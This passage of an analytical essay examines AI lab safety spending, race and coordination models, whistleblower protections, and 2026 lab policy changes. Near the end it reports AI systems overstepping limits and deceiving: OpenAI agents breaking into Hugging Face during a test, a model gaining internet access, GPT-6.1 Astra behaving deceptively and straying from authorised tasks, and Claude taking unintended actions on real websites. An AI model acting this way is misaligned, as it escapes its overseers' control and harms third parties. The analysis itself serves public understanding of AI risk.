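Later that month, the marketing company Movchan Agency published a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed silent about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

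We can't apply this figure to frontier labs without knowing how the agency found its respondents and how many there were. If it advertised for people with stories about staying silent, for example, we would expect a high percentage. "AI workers" could also include people who add chatbots to shopping websites. And the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the 82% could include people who once kept quiet while a salesperson exaggerated what a product could do.

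A better survey would ask a random sample of a lab's staff about the last time they had a safety concern, whether they raised it, and what happened next. The last question matters because people may keep quiet for two reasons. Some fear punishment, and legal protection could help them. Others expect managers to listen politely and change nothing, and a law against retaliation wouldn't persuade them to speak.

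### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. The 2024 letter argued that this was not enough, because many of the risks it described involved no lawbreaking.

California has since gone further with SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026. It forbids developers to punish certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Contracts can't take this protection away, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's old one could not lawfully prevent such a report. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally.

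The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Korbak's work might qualify, but a pretraining researcher such as Coxon would probably have to rely on the older laws. The protection also covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act, so it excludes reports to a newspaper or an outside evaluator such as METR. An engineer who believes only that her company is moving too fast may have no specific danger to report.

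## How much safety spending a risk estimate justifies

Even if everyone at a lab agreed about the danger and was free to act on it, they would still have to decide how much to spend. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks this question for a whole country in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the roughly $10 million at which US government agencies value a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). For comparison, the US gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

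Jones's main results count only people alive today, whereas many people who worry about extinction appeal to the huge number who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

### Jones's model

In the model, a typical person divides her income between consumption, *c*, and safety spending, *x*. After about ten years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. She chooses *x* to maximise

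*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*,

where *u*(*c*) is her wellbeing from consumption now, *δ*(*x*) is the probability of extinction, *V* is the value of the rest of her life if she survives, and *β* discounts that value because it lies in the future. The best level of spending satisfies

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *βV*.

She should spend on safety until another dollar spent on it would benefit her no more than a dollar of consumption.

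How much safety spending a risk estimate justifies depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction, half of which no amount of spending can remove. It also assumes that each sum equal to a year's GDP spent on safety halves the remaining removable risk. Spending 10% of GDP a year for ten years would therefore cut the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones tries a wide range of other assumptions.

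At the baseline, he finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for a decade. With a risk of 0.5% the figure is 8.3%, and with a risk of 2% it is 23.2%. In ten million simulations he ran with varying assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, though it was zero in a third of them.

These results are hard to reconcile with Jones's own inputs. Spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per person, but if it cuts the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, it buys safety worth only $25,000 (0.25% of $10 million). Even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones sets income over the ten-year period to 1, but enters the value of a life as 180, which is its value in years of consumption. In ten-year periods it would be 18. Correcting this makes safety spending ten times harder to justify, so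 the spending he calculates for a 1% risk becomes the right amount for a 10% risk.

| Risk of extinction without safety spending | Best spending, Jones's calculation (% of GDP a year) | Best spending, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3 | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8 | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2 | 0 |
| 5% | 33 | 8 |
| 10% | 40 | 16 |
| 20% | 46 | 23 |

(Jones gives the first three figures in the middle column. The others come from solving his equation.)

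The correction makes a person's risk estimate matter more. Given the other assumptions, an estimate of 1% justifies no safety spending, while an estimate of 5%, the median in the AI Impacts survey, justifies spending about 8% of GDP, or roughly $2.5 trillion a year.

The zeros are less convincing than they look, because Jones assumes that the first billion dollars removes hardly more risk than the thousandth billion. In practice, the most promising projects would probably be funded first. A simpler test in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a set of slides, avoids this assumption. Jones says there that it is easy to justify spending $100 billion on safety, which is a third of 1% of US GDP, or about $300 per American. If each life is valued at $10 million, that spending is justified by a reduction in extinction risk of at least 0.003 percentage points. For someone who puts the risk at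 1%, the money would have to remove only about 1/340 of that risk.

### Does the risk matter more than what money can do about it?

Jones's equation multiplies the size of the risk by the share of it that could be removed, and the same multiplication applies to a single researcher's choice of work. A 50% risk that could be cut by a tenth therefore justifies as much spending as a 10% risk that could be cut by half.

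The speed at which money removes that share works differently. The next table uses the corrected calculation and keeps half of the risk removable.

| Risk without spending | A year's GDP removes 5% of the removable risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| 10% | 0 | 7 | 16 | 13 |
| 20% | 0 | 22 | 23 | 16 |

If spending reduces the risk too little, the best amount to spend is zero, even for someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that everyone will die. If spending is very effective, the best amount can fall, because a smaller budget removes most of the risk. Whether to spend therefore depends largely on effectiveness, while the size of the risk has more influence on how much to spend. Two researchers with the same P(doom) could reasonably want budgets that differ by trillions of dollars. The big surveys asked researchers about the risk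 but not about how much they thought spending could reduce it.

Jones takes the development of AI as given, so nobody in his model can slow it down. He also ignores the limited supply of researchers, though a country that suddenly spent 8% of its GDP on safety research would run out of qualified people almost immediately. And he assumes that whoever pays for safety gets the full benefit, which is not true of a company.

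### Why a company would choose less

A company run purely for money, as in Kovarik's example, loses no more in a catastrophe than in bankruptcy. If it is worth $1 trillion, it would pay at most $10 billion to remove a 1% risk of catastrophe. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, the same risk costs 340 million Americans $34 trillion, so the country should pay 3,400 times as much as the company to remove it. The company's managers presumably want to live too, but if 1,000 of them counted their own lives at the same value, that would add only $100 million to what the company would pay.

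Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace to their source, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. Catastrophes are an extreme case of this common problem. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that provide AI and companies that build products on it, and finds that requiring a minimum level of safety from either group increases investment in safety.

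A person who cares about humanity can face the same incentives. *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) describes someone who must choose between deploying the largest AI model yet and trying to call off the project. She thinks there is a 1% chance that this is the model that threatens humanity, but calling it off would badly damage her career. If she would lose a tenth of everything she values in her career, she will deploy the model unless she values humanity's future more than ten times as much as that career, since a 1% chance of losing something worth ten careers equals a tenth of one career. Many decent people might not value it that much, especially if the catastrophe would come decades later.

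If she also thinks somebody else would deploy a similar model anyway, calling off the project does even less good. AI Impacts gives the example of a client who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human for $10,000. The client believes such systems are gradually disempowering humanity, but her own choice makes almost no difference to that, and hiring the human would cost her $9,900 more.

These examples show that people can knowingly take a risk that is bad for everyone, but not how often they do. They also fit customers and middle managers better than they fit the head of a leading lab, whose decisions could noticeably change the risk.

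### When the fastest team wins

Competition gives a lab another reason to spend less on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

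A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. But in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway, the disaster becomes more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

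*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero for two teams and 60% for five. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. If the two bitter rivals know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners.

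Every team in this race knows exactly how dangerous its choice is, so none is too optimistic, and each could choose to build a perfectly safe AI. A survey of their beliefs would find complete agreement about the risk but wouldn't explain why they took it. The model leaves out disagreement about the danger, regulators, and the possibility of slowing down together. Each team also chooses its safety level only once.

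Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers how fast labs go as well as how much they spend on safety. In the main scenario, three labs race through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that was best for all three jointly, the stage would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%. Requiring each lab to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, up from a twentieth, while leaving it free to race would cut the risk only to 53.6%. Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and set the strength of competition so that the labs would race, so these figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. But they suggest that a lab's safety budget could be a poor measure of its investment in safety if it doesn't reflect how fast the lab goes.

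*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 300 participants, playing in pairs, chose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Unsafe choices increased a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were about equally likely to choose unsafe development whether the maximum was 60% or 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were much more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage it, though that evidence was weaker. The researchers had not planned these last two comparisons in advance, and participants were risking only a bad result in a game, not anyone's life.

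### Two parties deciding whether to start

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer analyses a simpler choice. Two companies or countries each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever better successors. Starting is worth 1 to the party that does it and causes expected damage of *r* to both. If both start, the risks may add up. But if self-improving AI either always ends in disaster or never does, and we don't know which, a second project adds no risk.

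| Your payoff | The other party starts | The other party abstains |
|---|---|---|
| You start, and risks add up | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| You start, and risks don't add up | 1 − *r* | 1 − *r* |
| You abstain | −*r* | 0 |

If the risks add up, starting changes a party's payoff by 1 − *r* whatever the other party does, so both start if *r* is below 1. They are both better off than if neither had started when *r* is below 1/2, but both worse off when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. The second case is a prisoner's dilemma, and according to Gilson (2026), Jones thinks the labs are in one. If *r* is above 1, neither party should start, even if the other does.

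The damage, *r*, is the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the ratio of its harm to the benefit of starting. Suppose a catastrophe would do ten times as much harm as starting would do good. A leader who puts the risk at 3% should start and can expect a good result. At 8% she should still start, but she should also urge governments to agree on a treaty that stops everyone. At 15% she should refuse to start.

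If the two parties' risks aren't additive, even a leader who puts the risk at 15% may start. With *r* = 1.5, she gets −1.5 if she abstains while the other party starts, and −0.5 if she starts too. If the other party abstains, she should too. Conitzer compares this to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. If your neighbour is going to light candles anyway, you might as well enjoy some yourself, though you would both be better off in the dark. He suggests that people could end up in this situation out of habit, because they have always lit small candles and carry on when the shops suddenly sell only very large ones.

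Economists disagree about whether more danger slows a race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that it doesn't, because the model's catastrophe hurts both competitors equally, whoever causes it, so its size doesn't affect either one's decision whether to deploy first. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that two firms race when the risk is low, may race or hold back when it is moderate, and hold back when it is high. Tan assumes that the race is under way and the rival will keep going, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can pause at any time, so one that pauses can expect its rival to have reason to pause too. Labs that become more afraid may therefore slow down only if each believes the others would slow down in response.

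Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance makes the race safer, but the teams in their model cannot react to one another.

Conitzer says that treating the decision as a button is a convenient simplification, and that the truth about the risks probably lies between his two extremes. His two parties also agree on the size of *r*, but real developers disagree about it.

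### How the most optimistic developer can set the pace

Suppose the true risk of starting self-improving AI is 20%, and ten developers each make an honest estimate. Their errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average estimate will be about 20%, but the lowest will be about 5%. If nobody can stop the developer with the lowest estimate, the world will be exposed to a 20% risk if that developer finds a 5% risk acceptable.

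Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse this problem. Each member of a group can take some action alone, and each wants to do so only if it is good for everyone. If the action is in fact harmful, and each member has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the probability that at least one of *N* members goes ahead is

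1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Each of the ten developers has a 16% chance of estimating the risk at below 10%. If each would start only with an estimate that low, the chance that at least one starts is about 50% with four developers and 82% with all ten, even if none of them is greedy or biased. If private gains led each developer to accept a risk of up to 15%, the chance with ten would rise to more than 97%.

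One optimist can also change what the others do. In Conitzer's game, when the risks aren't additive and a catastrophe is ten times as bad as the benefit is good, a developer who puts the risk at 5% will start, because her *r* is only 0.5. The others, who put it at 20%, would have abstained if everyone else had. Once she has started, they do better by joining her, so an observer might conclude from their behaviour that they weren't worried.

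The 5% figure assumes that the developers' errors are independent. Developers read the same papers and hire from one another, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the lowest of the ten estimates would average about 9%. But people who think AI is too dangerous to build rarely start AI companies, so the ten developers may be too optimistic on average.

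Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers could share their evidence before deciding. A developer about to start could ask what it would mean if all the others had considered the same question and decided not to. Or the developers could agree to follow a majority vote. If the ten developers did this, the chance that development starts would fall from 82% to about 0.2%. But the vote would leave out people who never built the technology because they thought it was a bad idea, and Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that this could skew the result.

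Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own advice. Many people who acted against the judgment of their peers, including scientists and whistleblowers, did a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to the papers. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection also seems weaker for self-improving AI than for a leaked document, since a mistake with such AI could be impossible to undo.

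The curse also affects attempts to slow down. If a pause works only when every developer takes part, the developer with the lowest estimate of the risk can prevent it by refusing. For example, if nine developers put the risk at 20% or more and agreed to pause, the pause would still depend on a tenth who put the risk at 5%.

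## What labs spend on safety and whether it follows their leaders' expectations

Over eight days in July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development computing power for safety research. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家, takes this figure from a post that Anthropic published in September. The other frontier labs are not known to have disclosed as much. None of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is known to publish a yearly safety budget or a full count of its safety staff.

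### Four imperfect measures

Safety spending is hard to measure from company accounts, which usually list salaries and servers but not what they were used for. Anthropic's filing for its share sale gives a sense of scale. Mowshowitz reads it as showing that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing. If it spent 1% of its remaining cash on safety research, that would be $1.3 billion. The amounts that labs announce tend to be grants to outsiders, such as the $10 million that OpenAI offered for alignment research in December 2023, and are little guide to what labs spend internally.

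The number of safety staff at a lab depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His estimate left out people who work on privacy or on stopping users from making weapons. Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote the same month that their AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. The team had nearly doubled, but they did not give its starting size.

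Headcount also becomes a less useful measure of safety research as AI does more of the work, because a lab could now double that research without hiring anyone. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

Computing power is easier to check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research and thinks it could become an important tool in any coordinated slowdown. But it undercounts research that needs little computing power. Working out why a model lies may take a researcher six months and very few chips, while training the next model takes tens of thousands of chips.

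Delaying a release can cost a lab more than any of these, and the reasons for a delay are often unclear. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described an unreleased system, "Model 2", that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, up from 54.8% for its best earlier model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several good reasons Anthropic might have for not releasing it: it might have built the model only for internal tasks, think it too dangerous for the public, or not want to help its competitors. An outsider who counted the whole delay as safety investment could therefore be badly wrong.

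### Work that serves safety and the product

A lot of the work at a lab makes a model both safer and easier to sell. For example, companies want AI agents that stay within the tasks they are given, and so do people who worry about losing control of AI. Suppose a lab uses 6% of its research computing for work that is only about safety, 24% for work that serves both purposes, and 70% for making models more capable. Its safety share is 6% if it counts none of the mixed work, 18% if it counts half, and 30% if it counts all of it.

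Anthropic left this out, so it describes its 6% figure as conservative. It also left out a separate pool of computing power for safety classifiers, the programs that screen models' inputs and outputs. When it looked only at research and development carried out by AI, the safety share was about 12%.

Anthropic also does safety work that isn't research. In August, its monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by the company's own AI agents before they took effect, and blocked roughly 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further review, and about 50 of those go to a person. This work uses a lot of computing and very little human effort, so any estimate of the company's safety effort depends heavily on whether it is measured in chips or people.

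Outsiders can rely on such figures only if someone decides what counts as capabilities research and catches companies that mislabel it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think basic logging of computing jobs would not be enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. An error of that size might still allow auditors to detect a large cut in capabilities research, but it would make it hard to tell whether a lab's safety share was 3% or 9%.

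Dean and Larsen's example shows why the safety share alone doesn't fully measure a company's investment in safety. Their imaginary company uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities research if it doesn't slow down and 20% if it does. In the slowdown, more than half of its computing power serves customers. Slowing down would be a large investment in safety, even if the company did no more safety research than before.

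### The one-third proposal

In May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors proposed a much higher target in the Science paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. One co-author, Anca Dragan, leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

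Anthropic's 6% can't be compared directly with the proposed third, because the first is a share of computing power and the second is a share of the budget. As a rough example, if a lab spends 60% of its research budget on computing and 40% on staff, and safety gets 6% of the computing and a fifth of the staff, then safety gets 11.6% of the budget (3.6% in computing and 8% in staff). To reach a third with the same share of computing, nearly three-quarters of the research staff would have to work on safety. If computing takes 75% of the budget, the lab couldn't reach a third even if all its research staff worked on safety, unless safety also got a larger share of the computing.

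So Anthropic almost certainly spends less than the proposed third if mixed work doesn't count, but it might reach a third if mixed work does, since the proposal covers ethical use as well as safety and includes making models more honest and robust. Bengio and colleagues presented the third as a fair balance with spending on capabilities, not as the result of a calculation. In the economic models of ideal spending, the right amount depends on how much risk the money removes, so a third could be far too much or too little.

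### Leaders' expectations beside their labs' efforts

The heads of the five labs have all said publicly that very powerful AI is close. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said it could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. In 2023 he put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and in September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly".

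Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have signed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but neither is known for putting a number on that risk. In October 2025, Altman set a target of a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, with an interim target of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. Axios reports that OpenAI said it met the interim target on time. Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030 in a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He declined to give a probability of doom because it would suggest a precision he didn't have, though he thought the risk was above zero and probably not negligible.

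Mark Zuckerberg has long dismissed talk of doom, and wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight". Elon Musk of xAI said in March 2024 that he agreed with Hinton that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of ending humanity. He said at Davos in January 2026 that he expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of that year or the next.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best available source for a rough comparison of the labs. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a company survey. The table gives the experts' overall grades and their grades for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very advanced AI.

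| Lab | Leader's stated expectations | Known safety effort | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei: powerful AI by 2026 or 2027; 25% chance of a very bad outcome | About 6% of research computing in July 2026 (company's estimate) | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | Altman: automated AI researcher by 2028; serious extinction risk, no figure | About 16 AGI safety staff in August 2024 (former employee's estimate); no current figure known | C | D+ |
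| Google DeepMind | Hassabis: 50% chance of AGI by 2030; risk probably not negligible, no figure | AGI safety team nearly doubled between January 2023 and August 2024; size and budget not disclosed | C | D |
| Meta | Zuckerberg: superintelligence in sight; dismissive of doom | No figure known | D+ | F |
| xAI | Musk: AI smarter than any human by 2026 or 2027; 10% to 20% chance it ends humanity | No evidence of a meaningful safety team, according to the index | F | F |

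Amodei and Musk have given similar estimates of the risk, but their companies are at opposite ends of the table. Evidently a leader can think AI has a one in ten chance of ending humanity and still run a lab with little visible safety work. In March 2023, Musk signed a public letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he incorporated xAI the same month.

Musk's ideas about what makes AI safe may explain xAI's investment in safety better than his estimate of the risk does. When he launched xAI, he said the safest approach was to build an extremely curious, truth-seeking AI, because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. Someone who believed that would see less need for a separate safety team. xAI also started years after its rivals, and in the race models a team that is behind has more reason to cut corners on safety.

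Without Musk, the order of the table is what we would expect if leaders' fears drove safety effort. Of the other four leaders, Amodei is the most openly worried and his lab has the best grade, while Zuckerberg is the least worried and his lab has the worst. But that is only four companies, and Amodei is the only one of their leaders known to have given a probability. Even if fear and grades were unrelated, the most worried of five leaders would have a one in five chance of running the best-graded lab.

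Leaders' public statements may also differ from their private beliefs. A chief executive talks to investors, regulators and job applicants, who want to hear different things. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But shareholders can sue a company that hides a risk, so Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted the warning included whatever its founders believed. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus covered the subject only briefly and played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

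Some of the match between leaders' outlooks and their labs' grades comes from the graders' own views. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 pause letter, and three of the seven panellists (Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj) co-wrote the one-third proposal. They may well be right about what good safety work looks like. But a lab whose leader honestly thinks extinction is a fantasy will spend its money on other problems, and a panel that disagrees will fail it on existential safety. The overall grade also covers things such as military contracts and whistleblowing policies, which have little to do with how much a lab spends on research.

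Tracking each company over time would avoid some of these difficulties. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Future of Life Institute graders lowered OpenAI from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, and raised Meta from D to D+. To see whether the grades moved with the leaders' expectations, we would need their private estimates of the risk at both dates, and we have only their public statements.

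### Anthropic's plan for three kinds of future

In March 2023, Anthropic published *Core Views on AI Safety*, which is unusually explicit about how a lab's expectations should affect its work. The company said it did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe and described three possibilities.

In the optimistic scenario, existing methods such as training on human feedback are nearly good enough, and catastrophe from a safety failure is unlikely. Anthropic would then concentrate on speeding up AI's benefits and on nearer-term problems such as misuse. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it, and Anthropic would mainly look for safe ways to train powerful systems. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control an AI much more capable than people, and Anthropic would try to prove this and warn others. In a slightly less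 pessimistic case, the world might put its effort into safety research while "halting AI progress in the meantime".

Anthropic planned to work on better safety techniques and better ways of telling whether a system is safe, because both would be useful in all three cases. If the techniques kept failing, the tests would provide the evidence needed to persuade everyone else to stop. The company also noted that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very late, so it said it should assume it could be in a bad scenario until it had enough evidence to rule that out.

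The company's research still looks much like the plan in *Core Views*, with large efforts on interpretability, on supervising AI and on deliberately trying to make models misbehave. But *Core Views* gave no probabilities for the three scenarios and no share of resources for each kind of research, so nobody can say whether 6% of research computing is more or less than it implied.

Whether Anthropic has sounded the alarm is easier to check. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger admitted that the company had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, which is close to the evidence that *Core Views* said would point towards a bad scenario. The same month, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency laws are no longer enough and that governments need to do more. So Anthropic has sounded the alarm, though it did so while preparing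 one of the largest share sales in history.

Anthropic has kept building AI models. In its 2023 safety policy, it promised not to train more capable models unless it could first guarantee adequate safety measures. It removed this promise in February 2026, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Under the new policy, the company would consider a pause only if it was leading the field and faced a material risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that the old promise made no sense if less careful labs carried on. Later that year, Anthropic said it would pause only if other labs at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware.

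This retreats from the 2023 policy, which the company had promised to follow by itself, but it doesn't clearly breach *Core Views*, which described halting progress as something for the world to do together. The company had changed its view of its competitors, and therefore of how much good it would do by stopping alone. Kaplan's explanation did not depend on AI having turned out to be less dangerous. Anthropic's leaders were saying in public that they were as worried as ever, but an outsider who looked only at the policy might have concluded that they had become less worried.

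Anthropic's earlier behaviour suggests that its position in the race matters too. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, but did not release it until March 2023, partly to avoid speeding up the field. At the time, it had no product and few investors to disappoint. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows now believe Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic is still trying to show that AI can be both careful and commercially successful, so that labs compete on safety.

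### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI made a more specific promise on 5 July 2023, when it said it would give a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that date. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would try to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI justified the promise by saying that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human disempowerment or even extinction.

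The team never got close to that amount. In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, based on about half a dozen sources, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. When Leike resigned that month, he wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

Part of the problem was that nobody had defined the promise. One of Kahn's sources said the team was never told whether it would receive 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have refused every request for three years without technically breaking its promise.

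The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. In January 2026, the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that its computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. If "secured" meant the 2023 capacity, the team's 20% would have been 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 capacity. The share would have been larger if OpenAI was also counting chips it had ordered but not yet received. A promise of 20% of each year's computing power would have given the team far more and been much harder to keep.

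OpenAI may have failed to keep the promise because the leader who cared most about it lost his influence, which is a simpler explanation than that its leaders had stopped believing in the danger. Sutskever voted to remove Altman in November 2023, regretted it within days, and left the board. Meanwhile, other teams wanted the same chips for products that were suddenly making money. The people who wrote the announcement may have been sincere, but the company had no rule to protect the team's share once they were no longer in charge.

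### What changed in 2026

According to the 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause by themselves if their models became too dangerous. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the labs' voluntary system was eroding before governments had put anything durable in its place. OpenAI paused twice within three months of that report.

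| Date | Change | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its promise not to train without adequate safeguards | Growing competition, by its own account |
| 28 May | OpenAI publishes a framework for its safety practices | New legal requirements in California and the EU |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test |
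| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| 28 September | News that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had fallen short in alignment tests |
| 9 October | Anthropic says it has suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations | Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites |

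In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a training run in which a model learns from rewards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was also tightening its test environments, network access and permissions, and rewriting its safety rules. The second pause was broader. Together the two lasted about 25 days, or 7% of a year. Neither stopped all of the company's work, and OpenAI could have used some of the idle chips to serve customers or study safety, so the pauses probably delayed its progress by less than 25 days.

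OpenAI described its new rules in a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also write a safety case, an argument from evidence that a model is safe enough. A model must be reviewed before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. These rules may matter more than the pauses, because they slow the development of every later model a little.

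OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra without an accident forcing it to. Reuters reported that the company had planned to release the model in October, but that its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out by mid-November, so the delay seems to have lasted only weeks. Customers don't want a deceptive agent either, so OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation as well as the public.

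Anthropic probably lost few sales from the suspension, since it applied only to tests. But the suspension may limit what researchers learn. An AI that behaves well in a sealed test might not behave well on the real internet, and researchers can't observe that difference if they never connect it. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, already suspected that the tests labs publish do not represent how people actually use the models, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026).

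### Incidents, fears, law and publicity

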